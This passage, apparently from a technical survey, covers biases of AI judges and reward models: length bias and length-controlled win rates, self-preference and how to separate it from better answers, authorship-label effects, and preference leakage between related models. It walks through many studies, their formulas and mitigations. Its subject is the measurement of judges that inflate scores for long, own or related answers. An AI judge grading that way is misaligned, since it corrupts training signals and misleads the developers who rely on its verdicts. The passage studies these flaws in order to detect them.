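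The correction also worked beyond GSM8K. On RewardBench2, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067, while average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to held-out maths questions, the share of correct picks rose slightly with the correction, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Fein and colleagues didn't train a model on the corrected scores. The method requires access to a model's activations, so a developer can't apply it to a judge available only through an API.

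Subtracting points for length from every judge's scores would help with DeBERTa but make Skywork-Qwen-8B worse. Hou and colleagues found a similar split, with three judges that rewarded length and one that didn't. Judges differ in whether they have a length bias and in its direction, so an auditor has to measure both for each judge, on the type of task it will grade in training.

### Effects that change with length

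The strength of the bias can also depend on the answers' original length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on human preferences, then fitted a small network to predict its scores from length alone. Scores rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off, with slight dips in places. A test that pads 50-token answers could therefore find a strong bias in a reward model that barely responds to padding at 500 tokens. The auditor should pad answers of several lengths, including those typical of the training data.

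Zhao and colleagues' method, FiMi-RM, trains the reward model to keep predicting human preferences while making its scores as uncorrelated as possible with the fitted curve. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% when people had preferred the longer answer and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% when they had preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%, so it doesn't show either shift. Zhao and colleagues question whether zero correlation is the right target, since people may have good reasons to prefer a more detailed answer. Their curve can't separate those reasons from bias because it relates scores to length without holding content constant.

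### Length-controlled win rates

Many developers report a length-controlled win rate, a measure introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, and a judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The length-controlled version fits a regression to these verdicts and uses it to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the full equation, which in simpler notation is

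$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\right) + \delta_x\right)$$

θ is the difference in ability between the two models, ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and δ_x adjusts for how hard each instruction is for the two models. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length sways the judge, and tanh makes each extra word count for less as the difference grows. If the models are equally good (θ = 0 and δ_x = 0), φ = 0.8, and one answer is one standard deviation longer, the longer answer has a 65% chance of winning. Setting ΔL to zero lowers this to 50%. The length-controlled win rate is the average win probability over all the instructions with ΔL set to zero.

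According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the adjustment raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, to 0.98. This supports using the adjustment to rank models, but it relies on several assumptions.

The regression does not distinguish padding from useful detail. If a model's answers are longer because they contain more information, the adjustment can remove some of the credit they deserve. The equation also assumes that the effect of length always has the same direction, so it can't represent a judge that rewards length up to a point and penalises it afterwards.

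Each model must also have written some answers longer than the baseline's and some shorter. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. If a model's answers are always much longer, we can't tell from the data whether it wins because of ability or length. The paper suggests prompting a model for shorter or longer answers when one kind is missing.

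Length control changes how verdicts are combined but not the verdicts themselves. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), for example, the standard and length-controlled results on the Arena-Hard-v2 benchmark come from the same answers and judge decisions. A good length-controlled score for a trained model therefore doesn't show that the labels used to train it were free of verbosity bias.

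## Separating self-preference from better answers

A strong model may rate its own answers above a weaker model's because they are better. Measuring self-preference therefore requires an independent estimate of quality. The invented scores below show how self-preference can be misjudged without one. Models A and B each grade both models' answers from 1 to 10, and experts grade the same answers.

| Grader | A's answers | B's answers |
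|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Model B | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Experts | 8.1 | 7.1 |

The experts score model A's answers 1.0 points above model B's. When the models act as judges, A puts this gap at 1.4 points and B puts it at 0.6, so each shifts it by 0.4 points in its own favour. Without the expert scores, only A would appear biased towards itself, because B also rates A's answers above its own.

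Real judges show the same pattern. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight recent models ranked their own and one another's answers to 620 questions from clinicians without seeing which model had written each one. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, and Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own above only 18.8%. The other judges also usually ranked Opus first and Qwen near the bottom, but both models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did.

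### Early measurements and self-recognition

Early studies compared the scores a judge gave its own answers with the scores it gave other models' answers. The best known is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), in which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested judges on news summaries. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more, which suggested that recognition causes the bias.

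A correlation across models can't establish that self-recognition causes self-preference, because a more capable model may both recognise its own text more reliably and write better summaries. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment with a control, described below, and the apparent self-preference disappeared.

### Subtracting an independent judgment

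The experts in the invented table can be replaced by other models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which they call the gold judgment. Their DBG score is the rate at which a judge picks its own answer minus the rate at which the panel picks that answer:

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big]$$

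Here δ is the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and the rival answer, b is the judge's bias toward itself, and σ converts both into a probability of winning, as in the model of position bias. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, while the panel picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, which gives Qwen a DBG score of −2.2 points. Llama picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, so comparing the two judges without the panel would suggest that Qwen favoured itself.

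The score depends on how evenly matched the two models are. With b = 0.4, a judge gains 9.9 points if the answers are equally good, but only 1.5 points if its own answers are much better (δ = 3). The score also depends on the panel, which agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test pairs.

A more serious problem is that an incompetent judge can get a high DBG score without being biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, scored 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B, while Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models favour themselves less. But if the small model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time and it picks winners at random, it will choose its own answers 50% of the time and score 42 points without favouring them. Roytburg and colleagues' results on the same kind of task fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave its own inferior answers a 49.8% chance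 of winning and other models' inferior answers almost exactly the same chance.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* uses the other judges in the study as an independent estimate of an answer's quality. Its main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average rank the other seven judges give an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others rank an answer fourth on average and its author ranks it second, the bias is +2. The average bias was +1.22 positions, and all eight judges favoured their own answers.

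| Judge | Answer Rank Bias | Difference in score (0–5 scale) | Share of rivals ranked below own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
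| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The score column shows how much more generously each judge scored its own answers than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did but still ranked them far higher, which can happen if a judge is strict with everyone. An auditor who compares raw scores across judges should therefore adjust for each judge's overall strictness. Ranks avoid that problem, but a judge can't move its own answers up much if they already rank near the top. The other judges placed Opus's answers around second, so Opus could hardly have ranked them more than one position higher.

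Removing the scoring criteria from the prompt left the average almost unchanged, at +1.26, so the rubric didn't cause the effect, but the design can't show what did. A judge whose standard for a good medical answer includes listing every alternative diagnosis will write such answers itself and reward them whoever wrote them. If it gets a drug dose wrong when writing, it may miss the same mistake when grading. Physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers when the paper appeared, so the results show disagreement among judges rather than with experts.

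### Tasks with checkable answers

A program can determine which answer to a maths or coding problem is right, so no panel is needed. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions came from MATH500 (maths), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and MBPP+ (programming). Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

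They divided self-preference into a legitimate and a harmful part, using only pairs in which exactly one answer was right. The legitimate ratio is the share of a judge's votes for itself that were correct. The harmful rate covers the cases where the judge's own answer was wrong:

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{pairs where the judge picks its own wrong answer}}{\text{pairs where its own answer is wrong and the other is right}}$$

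The share of a judge's votes for itself that are legitimate and its harmful rate can both be high. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 180 of 200 such pairs and wrong in the other 20. If it votes for itself in 175 of the 180 and in 17 of the 20, then 91% of its votes for itself (175 of 192) are legitimate, but its harmful rate is 85% (17 of 20).

On MATH500, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were legitimate, but its harmful rate was 86% on that benchmark and 73% on MMLU. Across the judges, models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, although on the maths and knowledge questions they had higher harmful rates when they were wrong.

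Part of the reason may be that a strong model gets only the hardest questions wrong. A model that failed to find the right answer may well fail to recognise it in another model's response. A high harmful rate therefore doesn't prove that the judge favours answers because they are its own.

### Controlling for questions the judge gets wrong

Roytburg and colleagues test for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge votes for both equally often, authorship made no difference. Their measure is

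$$T = \mathbb{E}\big[s_J(o_J, o_R) - s_J(o_K, o_R)\big]$$

Here s_J(a, b) is the probability that judge J votes for answer a over answer b. The answers o_J and o_K come from the judge and another model, and o_R is a better answer from a third. The average covers only questions on which both o_J and o_K are worse than o_R. An auditor can run the test as follows:

1. Have the judge and several other models answer the same questions, and mark the answers with a program or independent graders.
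2. Keep the questions that the judge and at least one other model got wrong and a third model got right.
3. Have the judge compare its own wrong answer with the right one, in both orders, and record the probability it gives its own.
4. Repeat the comparison with the other model's wrong answer against the same right answer.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first for each question, then average the differences.

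A strong judge makes few mistakes, so this takes many questions. If it answers 95% correctly, collecting 200 wrong answers requires 4,000 questions.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experimental designs, using 16 models, nine data sets and 37,448 queries. The table gives selected results in percentage points. The third column shows the judge's average probability of voting for its own inferior answer, and the fourth shows what remained after the control.

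| Judge | Data set | Before | After | Judge's inferior answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MATH500 | 28.3 | −2.1 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0 | 19.3 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4 | 23.3 | 58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7 | −12.6 | 210 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5 | 22.9 | 324 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2 | −17.8 | 59 |

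The control reduced measured self-preference by 89.6% on average, and about half of the results stayed statistically significant. The reduction differed greatly between judges, which is hard to see in the averages, partly because a result that falls below zero counts as a reduction of more than 100% and offsets smaller reductions. On MATH500, the average reduction was 98.8%, but Qwen2.5-72B's measured self-preference fell by less than two thirds.

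The remaining self-preference is concentrated in larger models. On MMLU, it rose steadily with size among the Qwen2.5 models, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. This reverses the conclusion from the DBG scores, where small models looked worst. Most of the models in the study are now old, so the 10.4% figure may not apply to current judges.

The control has weaknesses. It matches answers only by whether they lost to the reference, so one may be nearly right and the other absurd. This matters most for open-ended tasks, where models also supplied the quality labels. Roytburg and colleagues checked the matching by comparing the overall win rates of the judges and their substitutes. These correlated closely (0.85), but that doesn't guarantee a fair match on each question. The negative results for GPT-4 could mean that it favours other models' summaries, or that the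 substitutes' summaries were better than its own.

It is also debatable whether a judge that accepts its own factual errors is showing self-preference. Suppose a judge's own answer is that a year on Mars lasts 500 days. It will mark that figure correct whichever model wrote it, and mark the true figure, 687, wrong. Under the control, this counts as error, since authorship plays no part. The wrong label does the same damage in training either way, but the distinction affects the remedy. Hiding the author's name won't correct the judge's mistake, so the developer needs a judge that gets the answer right or a reference solution in the prompt.

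### Self-preference under rubrics

Rubric judging asks whether a single answer meets each criterion, so the judge's own answer doesn't compete directly with another. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether this removes self-preference. They used criteria that a program could check, such as "no commas" or passing a particular software test, and looked at criteria that the answers had failed. Their ratio compares two error rates:

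$$R = \frac{\text{rate at which the judge passes its own failures}}{\text{average rate at which it passes unrelated models' failures}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, so a judge that is equally lenient with all models, including itself, still gets 1. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to 1 for Gemma-3-27B. GPT-5 was also the most accurate of the 12 judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A high ratio can come from a very low error rate on other models' code. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures has a ratio of 20. On IFEval, which checks simple formatting instructions, most ratios were only slightly above 1 and few were statistically significant.

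Pombal and colleagues considered the objection that strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. They sorted the code by how accurately all 12 judges had graded it and recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups with the hardest code and fell to zero in the easiest. General difficulty therefore doesn't explain the whole effect. Roytburg and colleagues' objection still stands, because GPT-5's own failed code always comes from problems it failed to solve, while it may have solved the problems that other models failed. Restricting both error rates to problems that GPT-5 had failed would make them comparable.

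In the same study, comparing answers in pairs produced significantly more self-preference than using rubrics. Rubrics are therefore safer, although the choice of criteria matters. On HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against criteria written by people, judges were especially lenient with themselves on communication, emergency referrals and criteria that describe faults. GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than its usual strictness would predict, measured against a panel of five judges. Gemma-3-4B scored itself 10.9 points higher, but the two Llama 4 judges were harsher on themselves than on unrelated models.

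### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoid the problem of unequal answers by selecting pairs that seem equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models to 100 AlpacaEval tasks on a 10-point scale. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. The bias is

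$$\beta_{\text{self}} = P(\text{picks own answer in both orders}) - P(\text{picks a designated third-party answer in both orders})$$

This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The second term comes from pairs that don't include the judge's own answer. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in both orders 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, which gives a bias of +0.307. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored +0.226. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.229, so it preferred other models' answers to its own. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to zero.

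The baseline that Yang and colleagues define corrects for position bias. It doesn't remove general preferences for style, although they say it does. It counts each third-party pair in both directions, so it equals half the share of pairs that the judge decides consistently. If a judge favors bullet points and uses them more than other models do, that preference will still count as self-preference.

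The matching is also approximate. The two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the margin that defines equal quality. Human experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time, though Yang and colleagues chose difficult cases for that check. An auditor who uses this method should have people examine a sample of the pairs and also match the answers in each pair for length and formatting.

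### What makes a judge favour its own answers

The evidence that recognition explains self-preference is mixed. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference increased with a judge's ability to identify its own text, and Chen, Wang and colleagues reduced self-preference by rewriting answers in a new style. But the new style could have this effect by making an answer less familiar, even if the judge never identifies its author. Recognition is also hard to measure consistently. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) found that models' accuracy at recognizing their own text depended on how the researchers presented the task.

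A judge may favour its own answers because their wording is familiar, even if it doesn't recognise them as its own. A text has low perplexity for a model when the model can easily predict its words, as it usually can with its own writing. According to *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues found that judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did. If familiarity explains self-preference, a judge would also favour familiar wording in answers it didn't write, including those from related models. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was less strongly connected with perplexity than with recognition or answer length.

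Shared mistakes explain cases in which the judge can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg and colleagues found that a judge was about as uncertain when comparing the right answer with another model's wrong answer as with its own (a correlation of 0.85). Their control shows that such mistakes account for much of the measured self-preference on many tasks, but they can't explain the roughly 20 points that remain for some large models, because the other model's answers were also wrong. However, part of that remainder may still come from the judge's beliefs if its own wrong answer contains a particular error that the other model's answer lacks.

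Authorship labels can change a score even when nothing in the answer reveals its author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences. The models wrote no text, so the selections didn't reflect their writing styles. Judges scored each selection from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

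Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness, and excluding two judges whose ratings fell mostly on two neighbouring scores. This is good evidence that judges don't generally prefer their own choices. It is weaker evidence about whether they prefer familiar wording, because every selection used sentences that someone else had written.

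Chae and colleagues then showed the judges selections labelled, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or as another language model's. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, and the true author made no significant difference. The effect had the same direction for all ten judges. Six of them both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. In a second experiment, on research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a 10-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

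Showing real model names had a different effect in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, where it reduced the average Answer Rank Bias from 1.24 to 1.15 positions on a subset of 200 questions. The two results can both hold, because a judge shown the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not recognize it as its own, and a model's reputation can influence every judge. Since the measure subtracts the other judges' ranks, the bias falls if they also move a well-known model up.

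A judge's written reasons won't reliably reveal such an influence. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), cited by Chae and colleagues, found that judges most preferred answers labelled as an expert's, followed by those labelled as a human's, a language model's and an unknown author's. The judges' explanations rarely mentioned the label and instead justified the choice by the content. A better test is to change only the label and compare the scores.

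### Reducing self-preference

Removing model names and phrases such as "your previous answer" from the judge's prompt is usually easy. It is harder in self-refinement, where a model revises its own work and the conversation shows who wrote it. But hiding names leaves most of the effect found in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, because that effect appeared even when the judges saw no names.

Rewording is meant to hide the author's style as well. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style. Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Rewriting requires an extra model call for every answer, and it can introduce mistakes or erase real differences in clarity. If the developer trains on the original answers, the labels also belong to rewritten versions that the trained model never sees.

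*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), by Mahbub and Feng, tested lighter changes, such as replacing words with synonyms. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same reading-comprehension setup. With the control, two of the three judges showed no self-preference (−6.5 and −7.6 points), while Llama 4 Scout still showed 6.5 points. Before rewording answers, a developer should check whether the judge favours its own wrong answers more than other models' wrong answers.

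Asking the judge to reason before its verdict gives inconsistent results. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that long reasoning reduced the rate of harmful self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, reasoning helped in some cases but increased self-preference in Qwen models and on MMLU. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote among judges from five model families was more dependable. It reduced self-preference on IFEval without lowering accuracy, but didn't eliminate it. Removing criteria on which the judges often disagreed also helped.

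Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better of two answers separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won at least three of these dimensions won overall. Judging each quality in turn was meant to reduce the influence of a familiar style. Across four strongly biased judges, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges identified clearly better answers about as well as before.

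Most of that improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three judges must have improved by less than 20% on average. LongCat's remaining bias, about 0.09, was still above the limit of 0.08 that Yang and colleagues set for an objective judge.

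## Testing for favouritism toward related models

A developer whose judge favours its own answers can use another model as the judge. This helps only if the new judge doesn't share the old one's preferences and errors, and models are often related in ways that their names don't show. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of relatedness between the model that writes training data and the model that judges the result. The two may be the same model, as when GPT-4o writes the answers that a smaller model learns from and later grades that model. They may be related by inheritance, meaning that one started as a copy of the other or was trained on its outputs. Or they may belong to the same family, such as two versions of Gemini, which usually share an architecture and much of their training data.

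Preference leakage is the inflated score that a trained model gets when its judge is related to the model that generated its training data. A self-preference test won't detect it, because the judge is overrating another model's answers, not its own.

A model isn't an independent judge of other models in its family either. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B mark free-text answers to hard exam questions without an answer key. It marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But Llama did better when the same questions were multiple-choice, getting 51% right to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

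### The preference leakage experiment

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B as both data generators and judges. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers, producing six student models. They avoided the instruction-tuned versions because these might already have learned from another model's outputs. The judges then compared the students in pairs on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions.

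The preference leakage score compares how two judges rate each other's students. Let W(A, B) be the share of comparisons that A's student wins when B is the judge. Then

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(A,A) - m_A}{m_A} + \frac{W(B,B) - m_B}{m_B}\right]$$

where m_A is the average of W(A, A) and W(A, B), and m_B is the average of W(B, B) and W(B, A). Suppose each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%. Both averages are 50%, each fraction is (60 − 50)/50, and the score is 20%. In one of the real comparisons, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% of the wins over Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. The score was 18.4%.

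A difference in quality that both judges notice doesn't produce leakage by itself, because it raises the better student's win rate with both of them. But the main score includes no independent measure of quality, so it can show that each judge rates its own student higher than the other judge does, but not which judge is wrong. The score also grows when the students are unevenly matched. Win rates of 30% and 10% for the weaker student differ by 20 points, as do 60% and 40%, but the first pair gives a higher score, 31%.

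The table shows the scores in per cent, averaged over the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues added the Claude pairs in a follow-up.

| Generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| Gemini-1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
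| Llama-3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5 | 0.9 |

A score near zero means the two judges rated the two students almost alike. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 may have been fair to both, or they may have shared a preference for the same kind of answer. To find out which judges caused the high scores, three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the annotators' majority vote, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

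The exact percentages depend on the judge's prompt. When Li and colleagues reworded it, the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7% to 38.7%, and the AlpacaEval score fell from 18.4% to 16.5%. They also tried students of 13 sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and found average scores between 23% and 35%. They conclude that leakage affects smaller students more, but the trend is uneven. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 3-billion-parameter student had the highest score. All the students were far smaller than current frontier models.

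### Degrees of relatedness

Li and colleagues varied the relationship between generator and judge for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
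| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers wrote a new data set, and a fresh Mistral student learned from it. The student was not trained on any text from the judge, yet the leakage was almost as strong as when the judge itself wrote the training data. An auditor therefore has to trace training data back more than one step, because a data set written by a small open model may still carry the habits of the large model that taught it.

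In the same-series test, GPT-4-turbo and Gemini-1.5-pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-flash. The leakage fell by more than half but didn't disappear. With the older GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.0-pro as judges, the leakage score fell to 2.8%. Some of that drop may be because the older models are worse judges, since random verdicts pull every win rate toward 50% and shrink the score.

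Developers often mix one model's answers with data from elsewhere. Li and colleagues replaced part of the training set with human-written answers or with answers from many other models, keeping the total at 30,000. Leakage rose with the generator's share of the data, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared.

### Imitating answers and learning from labels

The training method affected the score more than most of the relationships did. Supervised fine-tuning on the generator's answers gave the 23.6% in the table. For DPO, Li and colleagues first tuned the base model on human-written answers, then trained it on GPT-4o's or Gemini's choice of the better of two answers to each prompt. The average score was 5.2%. When they put four of the generator's answers in the prompt as examples instead of training the model, the average was −2.7%.

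A model that imitates answers can learn their author's phrasing, layout and tone from every token. A preference label shows only that the judge preferred one answer to another, so it carries much less of the judge's style. This difference matters to a developer who uses a judge only to label answers.

The 5.2% figure is imprecise, however. It is the average of 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval, for one pair of judges and one student model, and rewording the judge prompt changed another Arena-Hard score from −1.5% to 4.5%. The comparison also leaves out GRPO and repeated rounds of DPO, in which a judge can influence the trained model many more times. The score measures only how much the judge favours the student after training, not any other preferences the labels may have passed on.

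### What the judge responds to

Li and colleagues asked each judge whether its own student had written an answer, and which of two answers came from its student. Accuracy ranged from 41.0% to 53.2% on single answers and from 29.8% to 52.0% on pairs, where guessing would give 50%. After training on examples, BERT, a small language model from 2018, identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, against 33% for guessing. The students' answers therefore contain clear traces of their generators, even though the judges can't identify the source. For an audit, training a small classifier is a better way to detect a generator's influence than asking the judge.

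To find out which traces matter, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite the answers to neutralise their style, format or wording while keeping the meaning. They used Gemini-2.0 in place of Gemini-1.5, which was no longer available.

| Answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
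| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that judges rely mainly on style and format. The Llama and Gemini column supports this, because changing the wording made almost no difference there. But in the GPT-4o and Gemini column, any kind of rewriting removed a large part of the leakage. Much of that reduction may have occurred because passing every answer through the same model makes the answers more alike.

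Leakage was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths problems, and stronger on writing and programming.

### Correcting the verdicts

For this test, Li and colleagues used human choices as the measure of quality. They collected pairs in which one answer came from a relative of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, two open models trained on GPT outputs. GPT-4 was the judge. Their error bias has the same form as V, the measure of verbosity bias:

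$$E = P(\text{judge picks relative} \mid \text{people picked other}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{people picked relative})$$

Without any correction, E was 17.8 points. Neither telling the judge to be impartial (18.3) nor paraphrasing (18.7) reduced it, but step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 15.6. Subtracting one constant from all of the judge's preferences raised E to 20.7. Contextual calibration, which estimates a separate adjustment from held-out cases similar to the one being judged, reduced E to 7.3.

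The constant probably failed because the bias varies with the type of question. Contextual calibration needs human labels for each type, and a developer has to collect them again if the judge or the task changes. The paraphrasing result is also a reason to be cautious about the leakage score. Paraphrasing made two judges agree more in the earlier test, but here it didn't bring GPT-4's judgments any closer to people's.

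### Family bias with quality controlled

A regression can estimate family bias without training any students. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models to 596 prompts. Three people rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and correctness, and the nine models rated the same answers. In simplified form, the regression is

$$\text{judge's score} = a_j + b_j \times \text{human score} + \gamma_j \times \text{own} + \lambda_F \times \text{relative}$$

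The constant a_j measures how high judge j's scores tend to be, and b_j measures how closely they follow the human scores. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "relative" is 1 if another model in the judge's family wrote it and 0 otherwise. The family bias λ_F is the extra score that a relative's answer gets over an unrelated model's answer with the same human score. The separate term γ_j keeps self-preference from being counted as family bias.

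GPT and Claude judges favoured related models, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but most answers scored close to the maximum of 1, and a difference of 0.02 was at least as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding length to the regression barely changed the estimates.

The main weakness is the human ratings, because the three raters' chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.28. If their scores miss part of the real difference between strong and weak models, that part can show up in the regression as favouritism within a strong family. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with ratings from judges outside the families being compared, which makes this explanation less likely.

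*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) controls for answer quality by comparing judges. Judges from four open-weight families compared answers from all four families in pairs, in both orders, for 9,312 verdicts. No judge graded its own answers. The difference between a judge's support for its own family and its average support for the others mostly measured quality. It was 16.0 points for Qwen, which wrote the best answers, and −0.4 for Yi, which wrote the worst. The table therefore compares different judges' support for the same family.

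| Family | Support from own family's judge | Average support from other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The last column comes from unrounded figures. The average difference is 6.7 points, and it survived a control for human preferences on 248 pairs.

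Yi's result is less certain than it looks, because a judge that chose at random would also give Yi about 50%. Random choice can't explain Gemma's result, because its judge moved its family from below 50% to above it. The figures may also understate the bias, because Awuni and colleagues counted a pair as a tie whenever the judge picked different winners in the two orders, which happened in 55.4% of pairs.

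### Similarity beyond the family name

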